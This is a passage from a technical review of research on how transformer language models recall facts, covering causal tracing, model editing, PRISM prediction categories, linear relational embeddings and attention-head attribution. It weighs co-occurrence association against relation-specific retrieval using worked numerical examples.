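- expected share of statements whose fact appears only once = Σ p(1 − p)^(T−1)
- probability that the next statement gives a new fact = Σ p(1 − p)^T

These sums are almost equal when T is large. If 20% of the statements in the training text express a fact that appears there only once, about 20% of the statements in new text of the same kind will express facts missing from the training text. The second sum is also the error rate that Cabannes and colleagues derive for a memory with unlimited capacity.

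According to Kalai and Vempala, a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things are true, should give about 20% of its probability to statements about facts that were not in its training data. If these facts are arbitrary, like a stranger's birthday, the model can't distinguish the true statements from the many plausible false ones, so most of the statements it generates about them will be false.

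The argument uses facts that appear once in the training data only to estimate how many others are missing. It does not imply that a model forgets the facts it trained on once. It also concerns a model that generates statements freely, and a model that can decline to answer could avoid many of these errors. The argument applies equally to association and retrieval because it makes no assumption about how the model stores facts.

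Hu and colleagues address which wrong answer a model gives. They treat the model as weighing several interpretations of a prompt, each consisting of a cue (such as a name) and a task (such as a relation to look up). In a standard Bayesian calculation,

odds of the wrong interpretation = (its frequency in training / frequency of the right one) × (how well the prompt fits it / how well the prompt fits the right one)

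If the wrong interpretation is nine times as frequent as the right one, the model chooses the right one only when the prompt favors it by more than nine to one. When the prompt gives no usable evidence, the model chooses the more frequent interpretation. A model whose lookup has failed could guess in this way.

Hu and colleagues also prove that a model can follow a frequent shortcut even when the prompt contains evidence against it. But this result follows almost directly from their assumption that the prompt does not change the relative probability of the two interpretations. They accept that the assumption may fail if the model has learned from text in which both cues appear together.

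Their experiments are more informative. They wrote 2,925 questions that describe a scientist in terms that fit two similar candidates, then add one fact that rules out one of them. When models answered with only a name, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. Many of the errors occurred even though the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts, so missing knowledge can't explain those errors. Competition from a more frequent association could explain them, but so could a failure to compare the two candidates carefully.

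### How a retrieval mechanism can look like association

Nichani and colleagues describe two ways a one-layer model can answer every question in their task correctly. These closely match the two accounts of recall.

One design, which uses only attention, links each subject to all of its objects and each relation to all of its objects, then adds the scores. For "capital of France", Paris gets one point from France and one from "capital", while every other object gets at most one. This is the looser association account, and it achieves perfect accuracy here because Nichani and colleagues assume that no two relations share an object. "Born in" and "died in" share many cities, so the design would fail on a pair of people such as Ann, who was born in London and died in Paris, and Bea, who was born in Paris and died in London.

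The other design, which corresponds to the retrieval account, adds the subject and relation vectors and passes the sum to an MLP, a layer that can respond to combinations of its inputs. In the memory that Nichani and colleagues construct, the MLP in effect raises the overlap between two inputs to a power k, and a wider layer allows a higher k.

The power k determines whether the memory can recall the crossed pairs. Let the vectors for Ann, Bea, "born" and "died" have length 1 and be perpendicular to each other. The input "Ann + born" then has an overlap of 2 with itself, 1 with "Ann + died", 1 with "Bea + born" and 0 with "Bea + died". If the memory stores all four facts with equal weight, London and Paris tie at 2 when k = 1. When k = 2, London scores 2² + 0² = 4 and Paris scores 1² + 1² = 2, so the memory answers correctly.

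Even this kind of memory can show co-occurrence bias. Suppose it stores Ottawa once as the capital of Canada and Toronto five times as the largest city. A query for the capital then gives the following scores.

| Power k | Ottawa | Toronto | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 5 × 1 = 5 | Toronto |
| 2 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 5 × 1 = 5 | Toronto |
| 3 | 1 × 8 = 8 | 5 × 1 = 5 | Ottawa |

With k = 2, the memory combines subject and relation well enough to solve the crossed pairs, but it still returns Toronto because Toronto appears more often with Canada. Both accounts therefore allow wrong answers that co-occur with the subject. They also both allow failures on rare facts, a preference for common objects and better recall in larger models.

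Reliable success on crossed pairs separates the accounts, and measuring how much more frequent a competing answer must be to displace a stored fact could also help. In this memory, Toronto must be more than 2^k times as frequent as Ottawa to displace it, a threshold of 2 when k = 1 and 1,024 when k = 10. Passing mentions of Toronto, which are stored under Canada alone, would count in the same way. Researchers could estimate the threshold in a trained model by keeping the number of statements about Ottawa fixed and adding text that mentions Canada and Toronto together until the answer changes.

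## Tracing where remembered facts and guesses are computed

The two accounts of recall differ on how much the relation contributes inside the model. To study how models compute their answers, researchers have changed a model's internal states while it processes a prompt.

### Layers, positions and sublayers

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens and gives each token a state, which is a list of numbers. It then updates every state in a series of layers (GPT-2 XL has 48). Each layer adds two things to the state at each position:

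new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier positions. It has several attention heads, each of which can draw on different words. The feed-forward sublayer, or MLP, transforms the state at each position separately, so only attention can move information from one word to another. The model predicts the next token from the final state at the last position.

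In the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the last token of "Needle" is the first position where the model has the whole name of the subject. "Downtown" is the last position, where the model has to produce "Seattle".

A left-to-right model computes the state at each token only from that token and the ones before it. When the subject comes before the relation, the states at the subject's tokens therefore can't depend on the relation. If the subject is a building, for example, these states are the same whether the rest of the prompt is about its city or its architect. A model that looks up an object by subject and relation together can only finish the lookup later in the prompt.

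### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find the states that matter most for recalling a fact. They run the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial states of the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model lose the answer.
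3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean state at a chosen layer and position, then let the model continue.

If P is the probability of the right object, then

- total effect = P(clean run) − P(corrupted run)
- indirect effect of a state = P(restored run) − P(corrupted run)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring one state raised the probability to 40.1%, that state's indirect effect would be 40 percentage points.

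Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The average total effect was 18.6 points. Restoring the state at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half of it. Restoring only MLP outputs at that position had effects of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. States in the last layers at the last position also had large effects, as expected, because the model is about to produce its answer there.

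To check the role of the MLPs, the researchers repeated the tracing with the MLP outputs at that token fixed at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then had little effect, so these states must normally act through later MLPs. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and output remembered properties of it, which attention later copies to the last position.

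This is good evidence that information about the subject passes through those MLPs, but it doesn't show how the model uses the relation. The noise affects only the subject, so the relation words stay intact in all three runs. Both accounts also require the model to retrieve what is associated with a name. Distinguishing them would require corrupting or replacing the relation as well.

### Whether successful edits confirm the location

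Meng and colleagues tested their conclusion by editing facts in the model. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one matrix W in an MLP as an associative memory. The key k represents the subject at its last token, averaged over 50 short random contexts. The value v is a vector chosen to make the model produce a new object. The edit is

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where C describes how keys vary in a sample of Wikipedia text, and Λ is proportional to the difference between v and what W currently returns for k. This stores the new pair while disturbing the other memories as little as possible.

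"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested edits that insert false facts into GPT-2 XL, using 7,500 examples from CounterFact, a test set built for this purpose. After editing, the model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one for 100.0% of the original prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that should not have changed, it gave the right object the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before the edit. Edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, where tracing had also found large effects.

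The key contains the subject but no relation, and some edits affected answers about other relations. When the researchers edited the model to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine, it also wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. They count this as successful generalization. But strengthening a general link between Curie and medicine could have the same result, and the main tests don't measure whether other facts about the same subject, such as a person's birthplace, stay the same after the edit.

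Hase and colleagues found that tracing does not predict where an edit will work. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and edited each one at several layers. For edits at layer 6, the usual choice, success was slightly negatively correlated with the tracing effect at that layer (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

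ROME's average success score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little failure to predict. But the tracing effect was also almost unrelated to other measures of success and to the success of other editing methods. The experiments included erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the model to give the right object despite a corrupted subject, which closely resembles tracing. The tracing effect never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance in editing success.

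Hase and colleagues argue that this does not discredit causal tracing, because tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where a change can best alter its answer. Each layer adds to the same state, so an edit in one layer may override information from several others. They also note that tracing identified the last subject token as important, and that ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) rely on this argument when they use tracing to compare different kinds of prediction.

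More recent evidence suggests that successfully editing part of a model is only weak evidence that the edited behavior is located there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model answer more truthfully. They edited the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads whose outputs best allowed a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones. With a standard method, editing these heads worked much better than editing random ones. But when they searched for the best possible edit at each location, editing random heads often worked just as well. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and for five of them the edit was as effective as finetuning the whole model.

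This study examines truthfulness rather than individual facts, but the same problem could affect ROME. If good edits are possible in many places, a successful edit is weak evidence that the model stores the fact at the edited location. For the same reason, a mismatch between where edits succeed and where tracing points is weak evidence against tracing. The case for the middle-layer MLPs therefore rests mainly on tracing.

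### Enrichment, relation and extraction

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied how the relation enters the computation, using facts from CounterFact that the models completed correctly (1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J). Its main method, attention knockout, stops the last position from attending to chosen words over several consecutive layers (nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J).

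Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the effect occurred in earlier layers. From these and other results, Geva and colleagues propose three steps:

1. Early MLPs enrich the state at the last subject token with many words related to the subject.
2. Attention passes the relation to the last position.
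3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the right object from the enriched subject.

To study enrichment, they converted the subject's state into a ranking of the model's vocabulary and measured how many of the top 50 tokens were related to the subject. In the later layers, close to 50% were. The average of the subject's initial word vectors gave 4.1% in GPT-2 XL. Switching off the early MLPs reduced the share of related tokens by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

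This measure counts any uncommon word from Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved for the subject as related, so it depends on co-occurrence with the subject, as does the list of plausible objects in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". So the enriched state seems to contain loose associations as well as facts, and the first step fits both accounts.

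The third step, extraction, is better evidence for retrieval. In 68.2% of cases, the attention output at the last position in at least one layer ranked the model's eventual answer first. That answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so attention does more than copy the word most strongly associated with the subject. When the researchers blocked attention to the non-subject words, extraction occurred in only 31.5% of cases.

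However, the looser association account could also explain the jump from 1,000th to first, if some attention heads add the object's links with the subject and others add its links with the relation. The vocabulary ranking is also only an approximate reading of an internal state. Because the study included only correct answers, it couldn't show whether the same steps produce errors.

The roles of attention and MLPs also vary. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the last subject token. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, mainly studied 225 prompts about capitals in GPT-2 small and found a different arrangement. Attention heads copy the country's name to the last position, where a late MLP turns "France"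 into "Paris". One of the heads can also map some countries directly to their capitals. Late activity at the last position can therefore be part of recalling a fact, not just of guessing.

### Four kinds of prediction

Meng and colleagues and Geva and colleagues treated a correct answer as a remembered fact. But a model might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because her name sounds Swedish. Saynova and colleagues therefore developed PRISM (Precise Identification of Scenarios for Model behavior), a method for building test sets that separate such guesses from recall. It sorts predictions by three criteria:

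- Fact completion: the prompt calls for a fact, and the prediction is the right type of answer, such as a place for "was born in".
- Confidence: the prediction is among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the same question.
- No heuristics: the prediction doesn't appear to rest on surface cues, and the model has probably memorized the fact.

Predictions count as generic language modeling if they fail the first criterion and as guesswork if they pass only the first. Confident predictions count as either heuristics or exact fact recall. Saynova and colleagues built separate test sets for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, because the models differ in their knowledge and biases. The test sets cover seven relations: birthplace, place of death, citizenship, field of work, country of origin, place of formation, and the country or region a city is the capital of.

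| Prediction type | How they obtained the cases | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modeling | Wikipedia sentences cut off before an ordinary word | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | Obscure real subjects; answer in the top three for only one wording | 3,282 | 2,917 | 2,822 |
| Heuristics | Invented subjects; confident answer that matches one type of cue | 8,352 | 8,414 | 9,224 |
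| Exact fact recall | Popular real subjects; confident, correct answer with no cue detected | 1,322 | 5,481 | 5,995 |

They used Wikipedia page views in 2019 to separate popular from obscure subjects, with a cutoff of 1,000. Three filters detect cues:

- Word overlap: the answer matches part of the subject's name, as when GPT-2 XL says that the invented Olre Hellspirit was originally from "Hell".
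- Name: the answer is among the model's top ten tokens after "[name] is a common name in the following country" (or "city").
- Prompt: the answer is among the top ten when "he", "she" or "it" replaces the subject. GPT-2 XL gives the invented Balo Windhair Canadian citizenship, apparently because of this kind of cue.

#### Guesses in the standard test set

Saynova and colleagues then applied these checks to the 1,209 CounterFact facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and found that 510 of the answers might rest on heuristics: 335 on the prompt, 155 on the name and 20 on both. They also judged about 365 facts unlikely to have been memorized, because their subjects had fewer than 1,000 page views. The two groups share 172 facts. Only about 478 facts, or 40% of the test set, had a popular subject and no detected cue. Some of these could still be unconfident guesses, since CounterFact has only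 one wording per fact and the researchers couldn't check whether the model's answers stayed consistent across wordings.

The figure of 510 may be too high because the name filter can flag facts that the model remembers. If a model knows that a famous person was Italian, it might answer "Italy" even when asked where the name is common. But the filters also miss cues. GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 confident answers about invented subjects that no filter flagged. For example, it linked "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy. Either way, a correct answer on CounterFact is not reliable evidence that the model recalled the fact.

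#### What tracing and blocked attention show

To compare predictions with different probabilities, Saynova and colleagues divided each indirect effect by the total effect. They traced 1,000 cases of each type. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL, and tracing in the two Llama models supported the same conclusions.

| Prediction type | Where restoring a state had the most effect | Drop in probability, subject blocked | Drop in probability, other words blocked |
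|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | Middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guesswork | Late layers at the last position | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics | No single decisive position | Little or none | About 20% |
| Generic language modeling | Late layers at the last position | 7% | 50% |

(Two of these figures are uncertain. "15% to 45%" may mean 15%, compared with 45% in Geva and colleagues' study. The paper assigns the 20% drop to "non-relation" positions, which is probably a slip for "non-subject" positions, because it reports no drop from blocking the subject.)

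Only exact fact recall clearly showed the middle-layer peak that Meng and colleagues had found. Saynova and colleagues conclude that guesses and heuristics depend more on late MLPs at the last token position. For heuristics, they base this mainly on converting MLP outputs into vocabulary rankings, because tracing showed no decisive position.

The average for heuristics also combines different effects for different cues. Blocking the subject slightly lowered the probability of answers based on a name but raised that of answers based on the prompt. The increase makes sense because blocking the subject leaves the prompt cue in place. The small decrease for names is more surprising, since the model needs the name to make such a guess. Information about the name may reach the last position through layers outside the blocked window, a limitation that Geva and colleagues acknowledge.

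Saynova and colleagues also traced a mixture of 330 cases of exact recall, 340 of heuristics and 330 of guesswork. The average effect again peaked in the middle layers at the last subject token, even though 67% of the cases were not exact recall. This can happen if the effects are much larger for exact recall than for the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that restoring a state recovers 30% of the lost probability for exact recall and 3% for the other cases. The average is then 0.33 × 30% + 0.67 × 3% = 11.9%, and most of it comes from the third of cases that are exact recall.

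The result shows that the classic pattern can appear in an average even when most of the predictions do not follow it. The researchers do not claim that earlier studies had this particular mixture.

### Whether PRISM separates association from retrieval

PRISM provides good evidence that a model processes different kinds of correct answers differently, but it was not designed to isolate subject-object co-occurrence, and none of its four groups does. The subjects in the heuristics group are invented, and as far as the researchers could check, their full names never appear in the training text. Their co-occurrence count with every object should therefore be zero, so any bias in the answers must come from parts of the name or from the prompt.

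The exact-recall group may include answers that rest on co-occurrence. Its subjects are popular and the model's answers are correct, as in "Palermo is the capital of Sicily". As with Paris and France, ranking by co-occurrence would probably give the same answer. The filters would not detect such answers, because the cue is in neither the name nor the prompt. The middle-layer peak could reflect either a stored fact or a strong association.

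The groups also differ in how familiar their subjects are. The exact recall group uses popular subjects, the guesswork group uses obscure ones, and the heuristics group uses invented ones. A model may have more information to add to the state of a familiar name, which would produce a larger middle-layer effect however the model chose its answer. A small neural network could identify the type of prediction from the tracing results with 72% to 78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance, but it might have relied partly on how familiar the subject was.

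Prediction probability may also cause some of the differences. The main tracing results use the most probable predictions in each group. In a separate test with low-probability predictions, states at the last position had larger effects. For GPT-2 XL, the 1,322 cases of exact recall come from only 191 facts, many of them repeated in several wordings, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,322 separate facts would.

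In exact recall, blocking attention to the subject had a much larger effect than blocking attention to the other words, but this is not clear evidence for the association account. The last word of the prompt is usually part of the relation, and the model can still use it when attention to other positions is blocked. In "was born in", for example, "in" already indicates a place. The measurement also shows only how much the right answer's probability falls, not whether another relation would have led to a different answer.

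### An experiment that would isolate co-occurrence

A better test would hold familiarity and co-occurrence counts constant and vary only whether the training text states the fact. One could train small models on text about invented people, with randomly assigned names and 200 documents per person. Some documents would give city A as the person's birthplace. Others would mention the person and city B in separate sentences, without stating a connection between them.

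| Group | Documents stating birth in A | Documents mentioning B | Documents naming no city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| Mention only | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| Competition | 50 | 150 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 200 |

The researchers would then ask the model where each person was born. Each person in the first two groups appears with one city in 50 documents, so the joint count can't explain a difference between those groups. If the model often answers B for people in the mention-only group, and much more often than for people in the last group, it is using co-occurrence.

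The next step would be to trace answers of similar probability from the first two groups. If restoring the middle-layer states at the subject recovered both kinds equally well, the peak would reflect the strength of the link between the person and the city, not a stored fact. One could also replace the states for "was born in" with those for another relation. Under the retrieval account, this should disrupt the stated birthplace A more than the merely associated city B. In the competition group, the same tests would show whether the model uses the same parts to produce B in error as it does to produce correct answers.

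No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have combined these steps, though some have carried out parts of the experiment. Tong and colleagues trained models on facts about 50 pairs of fictional people, controlling how often the models saw them. They varied how unequally the training text presented a fact that was true of both people in a pair, then measured which person the models preferred when a question mentioned that fact. As the imbalance rose from zero to its maximum, the average shift in preference increased from 0.028 to 0.232 in Qwen2.5, from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama 3.2 and from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral 3.

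This is good evidence that frequency changes answers, but the training text stated the facts instead of just mentioning the names together. The experiment also can't show where models normally store such information, because the researchers trained only the last four layers.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) examines errors on real questions and measures how often the entities in a question co-occur with possible answers. In one example, a model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The paper attributes the error to the strong link between computer scientists and the association. PRISM lacks cases like this, in which a wrong answer has a measured link to the words of the question. But one example can't show how common such errors are,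 and the co-occurrence figures don't show how the model produced the answer.

The work closest to the tracing part of the experiment is *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025). They separate errors that follow associations learned in training from errors that don't, and compare how the model internally processes both kinds with how it processes correct answers. They argue that errors driven by association resemble factual recall internally, because both depend on strong statistical links stored in the model. If so, a middle-layer peak at the subject would show that the model has learned something about the subject, but not that it has retrieved the fact in question.

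## Frequency and the internal form of a relation

Causal tracing shows which internal states matter for recall, but not how the model gets from a subject to an object. For some relations, one simple formula describes this step well for nearly every subject. These are mostly relations whose subjects and objects often appear together in the training text, so frequency may affect the form of the computation.

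### Linear relational embeddings

The formula comes from Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. Let s be the model's state at the last token of the subject, in one of the earlier or middle layers, and let o be the final state from which the model produces the first token of its answer. For a relation r, the approximation is

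o ≈ βW_r s + b_r

where W_r is a matrix, b_r is a constant vector, and β is a number, usually above 1, that corrects for W_r's tendency to understate how much o changes. This is a linear relational embedding. The researchers don't train it. They take eight example subjects, calculate how a tiny change in each number of s would change each number of o, and average the results to get W_r. The constant b_r is the average of what remains, o − W_r s.

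They judge the formula by two measures:

- Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the formula gives the same first token as the full model.
- Causality is the share of cases in which the formula, run backwards, shows how to change the model's answer. The model says that Miles Davis plays the trumpet and Cat Stevens the guitar. The researchers calculate the edit W_r⁻¹(o′ − o), where o is the final state for Davis and o′ the one for Stevens, and add it to the state for Davis. The edit succeeds if the model then answers "guitar". (In practice they use an approximate inverse.)

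Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, using only facts that the model recalled correctly. Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations. It was much lower when they applied the formula to the subject's initial word vector, so the map depends on information that the early layers add to the subject. For some relations, such as a company's chief executive, the formula often disagreed with the model's correct answers. A model can therefore recall facts without using anything close to a single linear map.

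### Co-occurrence and linear maps in OLMo and GPT-J

Merullo and colleagues, in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked whether frequency explains why only some relations have such a map. They used 24 of the 25 factual relations from the same data set, dropping the continent of a landmark because 74% of its answers were Antarctica. They fitted a separate map for each relation in OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B and GPT-J. For the OLMo models, they used eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to about 2 trillion training tokens, and counted co-occurrences within the training batches up to each checkpoint. For GPT-J, they had to use counts over whole documents.

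They relied mainly on causality because faithfulness can be trivially high. If an early checkpoint gives the same answer for every subject, a formula that always returns that answer is perfectly faithful.

Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects co-occur. The correlations with subject frequency (0.66) and object frequency (0.59) were lower. Average causality was above 0.9, which the researchers call nearly perfectly linear, for relations with at least this many co-occurrences per pair:

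| Model | Average co-occurrences |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | About 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | About 4,000 |

Larger models may need fewer co-occurrences, but Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to show this. Some relations below the threshold also had good maps.

Relations that had passed the threshold by 41 billion tokens usually had a good map already, while relations with low counts often still lacked one at the end of training, so a long training run alone does not produce the map. But the relations differ in more than frequency. Among the five that the researchers highlight, the best map is for a country's largest city, followed by a country's currency, a company's headquarters, a company's chief executive and a star's constellation. Countries are more famous than stars, and the training text probably states facts about countries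 in more varied ways. When the researchers tested eight commonsense relations, such as the color of a fruit, the correlation fell to 0.42, perhaps because co-occurrence is a poorer measure of how often the text states that kind of fact.

#### Averages over relations

The thresholds apply to a relation's average co-occurrence count, so a relation can pass even if most of its facts are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a relation has 100 pairs, of which ten co-occur 10,000 times each and the other 90 only 20 times each. The average is 1,018, which would pass the threshold for OLMo-7B. A map formed mainly from the common pairs might also work for the rare ones if the model has stored something about their subjects, but the correlation can't show whether this happens.

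Stars are the main exception to the link between linear maps and accurate recall. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when the prompt contained five solved examples, but causality was only 44%. Each star and its constellation co-occurred about 21 times on average in the whole training text. The model had clearly learned something about these rare pairs, but Merullo and colleagues leave open how it recalls them. Accuracy far exceeded causality for only one other relation, also low in frequency, which links a product to the company that makes it. At one point during training, causality instead exceeded accuracy, by 65% to 42%, for the country a food comes from. In the final model, the two measures differed by 11 points on average.

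#### Predicting counts from the model

If linear form depends closely on co-occurrence, one should be able to use the model alone to estimate how often a subject and object appear together. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression to estimate these counts, and the counts of objects alone, from measures of the linear maps and the model's log probabilities. On relations left out of training, its estimates of object counts were within a factor of ten for about 70% of objects. By the same measure, its estimates for pairs were only slightly better than always predicting the average.

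They also trained the regression on one model and tested it on another:

| Prediction based on | Object count, GPT-J | Object count, OLMo | Pair count, GPT-J | Pair count, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-map measures | 65% | 49% | 76% | 68% |
| Log probabilities | 42% | 41% | 66% | 60% |
| Average count only | 31% | 41% | 57% | 67% |

The pair counts cluster around their average, so predicting the average already scores well. For OLMo, the linear-map measures improved on that score by only one point, with a standard deviation of eight. Individual predictions could also be far off. Princess Diana, the mother of Princes William and Harry, appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the regression estimated 5,826 times from William's entry and 131 from Harry's.

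The close correlation across relations therefore says little about any one pair, as with the grouped and individual results in the corpus studies.

### Whether the map depends on the relation

In the strict association account, the relation has no effect on the ranking of objects, so a good map for each relation is not what one would expect. But fitting a separate map for each relation doesn't show that the maps differ in the way retrieval requires. If u(o) is the vector the model uses to score an object, the formula gives (leaving out β)

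score(o) = u(o) · W_r s + u(o) · b_r

The second term depends on the relation but not on the subject, so it can favor capitals in general when the question asks for a capital. If W_r were the same matrix W for every relation, the first term would depend only on the subject and object. The formula would then reduce to the looser association account, which adds the two links.

Relation-specific matrices make it possible to answer correctly for crossed pairs. Suppose Ann was born in London and died in Paris, while Bea was born in Paris and died in London. Let each person's state contain two numbers, one for birthplace and one for place of death, with +1 for London and −1 for Paris. Ann is then (1, −1) and Bea is (−1, 1). Reading the first number for "born" and the second for "died" gives all four correct answers, and each reading is a linear map. A single map shared by both relations cannot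 give all four, whatever constants one adds for "born" and "died", just as adding two links cannot.

Hernandez and colleagues provide some evidence that the matrix matters. A version that uses the identity matrix for every relation and varies only the constant, o ≈ s + b_r, was much less faithful than the full formula. However, the full formula might do better only because its matrix converts a middle-layer state into a final-layer one, which a matrix shared by all relations could also do. A stricter test would swap the matrices for "born in" and "died in" while keeping each relation's constant. If the answers stayed the same, the matrices would not be selecting the fact.

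The causality score is similarly incomplete. It measures whether an edit makes the model say that Miles Davis played the guitar, but not whether the model still gives his birthplace correctly.

#### A readout that ignores the relation

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* gives a reason to read the frequency result cautiously. In OLMo 3 7B, the linear maps were faithful for 87.5% of capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. The study predicted such differences with an "entity lens", which estimates what the model is likely to output about a subject before it is given a question. The lens is built like a linear relational embedding, but from the neutral prompt "[name] is known for". It uses one set of reference subjects for all questions about countries, another for those about people, and so on.

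Across 28 relations, the better the lens ranked the model's answers, the more faithful the relation's linear map was (rank correlation 0.74). The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when the researchers left out one type of subject at a time, and rose slightly when they adjusted for how many subjects share an answer. The answer's overall frequency barely correlated with faithfulness (−0.11), so a preference for common words doesn't explain the result.

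To check the lens, the researchers had the model write freely about each subject and recorded how often the right object appeared.

| Relation | Object appears in free text | Object among the lens's top five words |
|---|---|---|
| Country of a city | 96% | 71% |
| Capital of a country | 29% | 42% |
| Largest city of a country | 21% | 42% |
| Constellation of a star | 48% | 6% |
| Father of a person | 11% | 1% |

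A linear map may therefore work well mainly because the subject strongly evokes the object. Frequent co-occurrence could plausibly have this effect, which would explain the correlation in the OLMo models even if the relation plays no special role. The model often mentioned the constellations in free text, but the lens rarely found them. OLMo 3 may have this information in a form that the lens can't detect, which would fit the high accuracy and low causality in the earlier OLMo model.

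But a subject can evoke several objects at once. The lens puts the capital among its top five words for 42% of countries and the largest city for 42%, but it doesn't identify which one a question asks for. So the relation has to contribute something, through either the matrix or the constant. The study also cites Valer and colleagues (2026), who found that the quality of linear maps varies with the wording of the relation. Co-occurrence counts don't change with the wording, so they can't explain that variation.

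### Adding up evidence from the subject and the relation

Linear maps summarize what the model does without showing which parts do it. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied those parts in Pythia-2.8b, using 106 handwritten prompts for ten relations. Attention heads and MLPs add their outputs to the model's state, so one can convert each component's output into logits (scores for possible answers) and see how much that component raises each one. This ignores indirect effects, in which one component changes what a later one does. The researchers also split each attention head's output into the part that came from the subject's tokens and the part that came from the relation's tokens.

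They found four kinds of contribution:

| Component | Answers it raises | Share of the right answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Objects linked with the subject, whatever the question | 18% |
| Relation heads | Objects that suit the relation, whatever the subject | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both kinds | 27% |
| MLPs at the last token | Objects that suit the relation | 30% |

One subject head raises the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt is about his country of origin. A relation head for capitals raises the scores of London, Paris and Madrid whichever country the prompt names. Both kinds of head raise the score of the correct answer. When prompted for the country of the Eiffel Tower, the model ranked France first, Belgium second and Paris third. Belgium fits the relation because it is a country, and Paris fits the subject because the tower is there.

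The relation had a large effect on the answers, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the model gives it little weight. The researchers measured how much the model's loss increased when they removed each component's direct contribution. In six of eight relations, removing the relation heads raised the loss more than removing the subject heads. For sports, the loss rose by 254% without the relation heads and by 17% without the subject heads.

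#### How close this comes to the looser association account

A sum of subject heads and relation heads is nearly a literal version of the looser association account. It would fail on the Ann and Bea example, but it can answer the questions in this study because usually only one object fits both the subject and the relation. The researchers chose facts of this kind, such as sports and capitals, and left out prompts with more than one good answer. They also kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens.

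A small change would allow such a model to solve crossed pairs. Let A_h(r) be how strongly head h attends to the subject when the relation is r, and let v_h(s, o) be how much it then raises object o. The heads' total contribution is

Σ over heads h of A_h(r) × v_h(s, o)

If the attention is the same for every relation, this total depends only on the subject and object. The model can recall all four facts if one head carries birthplaces, another carries places of death, and the question determines which of them attends to the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found heads whose attention depends on the relation, including one that attends to the subject more when the prompt asks for a country or city. But they found only a handful of cases, all involving countries, and considered this mechanism relatively unimportant for their prompts.

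Larger models may combine information from the subject and the relation more. In Pythia-2.8b, the researchers swapped the outputs of the top relation heads between prompts about different athletes, and performance did not fall on average, so these heads carried little information about the athlete. In Pythia-6.9b, a head attending only to the relation's tokens raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. Information about the subject must have already reached those tokens, where a model could combine it with the relation.

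#### A weak relation signal

An additive model can encode the correct fact and still output a wrong answer that often co-occurs with the subject. The invented scores below illustrate this for a prompt that asks for the capital of Canada.

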